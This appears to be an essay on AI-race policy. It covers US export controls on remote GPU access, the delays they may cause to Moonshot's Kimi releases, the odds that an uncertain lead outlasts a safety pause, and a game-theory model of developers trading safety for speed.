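The interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites that pool their resources count as one data centre. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17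 February 2027, to get a licence. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

Moonshot was especially exposed because it trains on rented computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Unnamed people familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost foreign computing power altogether, the interval between major releases would grow from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. 陳 also relays a report that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia computing power in Indonesia.

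The rule was not the only cause of delay. Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times. Moonshot was already looking for substitutes. It had rented more capacity in Europe and planned to discuss training on Chinese chips. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that it had started distilling from those companies' models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

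How much such a delay adds to the American lead depends on what causes the longer interval between releases. Suppose a lab's models are four months behind when they come out. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows to ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. So if each new model is still only four months behind at release, the rule adds about three months to the average lead, and less if other Chinese labs release models in between. But if each model makes only the same advance as before and takes twice as long, the lab progresses at half its former speed, and its lag grows by six months every year.

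Kimi K4 will be an early test of the forecast, which puts its release in mid-2027. Moonshot's old schedule pointed to January 2027. A release in January or February would suggest that the company had found other computing power or already had enough. The leaks in COCOM's controls are a reason not to assume that the rule will block all access.

### A 12-month pause on an uncertain lead

Suppose a plan needs a 12-month pause, and the best estimate of the lead is 18 months. The plan seems to have six months to spare, but the estimate could be wrong. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ months, the chance that the lead lasts through the pause is

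Φ((18 − 12) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a σ of 9 months the chance is about 75 percent, and with a σ of 18 months about 63 percent.

The shortfalls are much larger in the second case, even though the two figures are close. Plans that fail fall short by about five months on average with a σ of 9, and by about 12 months with a σ of 18. In the typical failure with a σ of 18, the rival had therefore caught up with the leader before the pause began.

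The measured lead is much closer to seven months than to 18, which changes the result. The table shows the chance that the lead outlasts the pause.

| Estimated lead | Pause | If σ is half the estimate | If σ equals the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 75% | 63% |
| 7 months | 12 months | 8% | 24% |
| 7 months | 3 months | 87% | 72% |

In the middle row, the wider margin of error improves the odds because a plan that fails on the best estimate can succeed only if that estimate is wrong. This is a poor reason to adopt the plan. A three-month pause with a seven-month lead has better odds than the original plan had with an 18-month lead.

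The lead also shrinks by a month for each month of the pause. An 18-month lead falls to 12 months after half a year and to six by the end, so the leader would lose it by pausing for another 12 months if the safety work ran late. A leader who wants to be six months ahead when work resumes needs a true lead of at least 18 months at the start, and the chance of having one is 50 percent whatever the value of σ.

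All of this assumes the rival moves at the leader's past pace. A rival that moves one and a half times as fast, as Samsung did in memory chips, would cover the 18 months in 12, and the chance of getting through the pause would also fall to 50 percent.

The CIA's estimate of the Soviet lag in mainframes grew by about half when its analysts counted quantity and quality as well as delivery dates, and its forecasts that gave dates were off by about two years on lags of seven years or more. Errors of this size support a σ of half the estimate for a lead that analysts measure today and the leader uses immediately. For AI models, even that σ may be too small, because DeepSeek V4 was two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another.

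The wider spread is more suitable for plans that rely on a lead several years from now. Assuming that Samsung's lag would stay constant produced an error as large as the lag itself within nine years, and Japanese chipmakers overtook their rivals in roughly a decade. A government in 2026 that counts on an 18-month lead in 2030 has no better grounds for confidence, because Chinese labs, like those companies, have capable engineers and some access to the leader's technology.

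### Slowing down or racing

A short or uncertain lead can still be worth having, because without one a developer would lose first place by pausing for even a week. A leader can keep its pause shorter than its lead, and three months of safety work on an almost finished system may be more useful than a year of it earlier. The leader can also watch its rival and resume development if the rival gets too close, although it may learn of the rival's progress late because major releases are six or 12 months apart.

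*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) supports this view up to a point, using a simple model in which two teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if the other team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures hostility. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

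Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and both teams know it. The follower can overtake only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, so that is the most it can expect from doing so. By staying behind it expects (1 − e) × s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and the same hostility, the maximum is only 0.2, though that is still safer than zero.

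The same formula gives a case against relying on a lead, because the measures that extend it can make the rival more hostile and cancel the gain. Raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 adds no safety if hostility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Critics think export controls have had this effect. Triolo notes that Beijing responded to the controls with its own licensing rules on rare earths in April 2025, and says the controls sped up Chinese investment in domestic chips. Supporters can reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, so some of the hostility would have existed anyway.

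A leader that plans to pause later also has a reason to move faster now, so that it has a longer lead to use during the pause. Its rival sees only the faster pace and has to trust that the pause will come.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. A published estimate that a rival is five weeks behind could therefore make a pause harder to defend, even if the true lead on the most dangerous capabilities is much larger.
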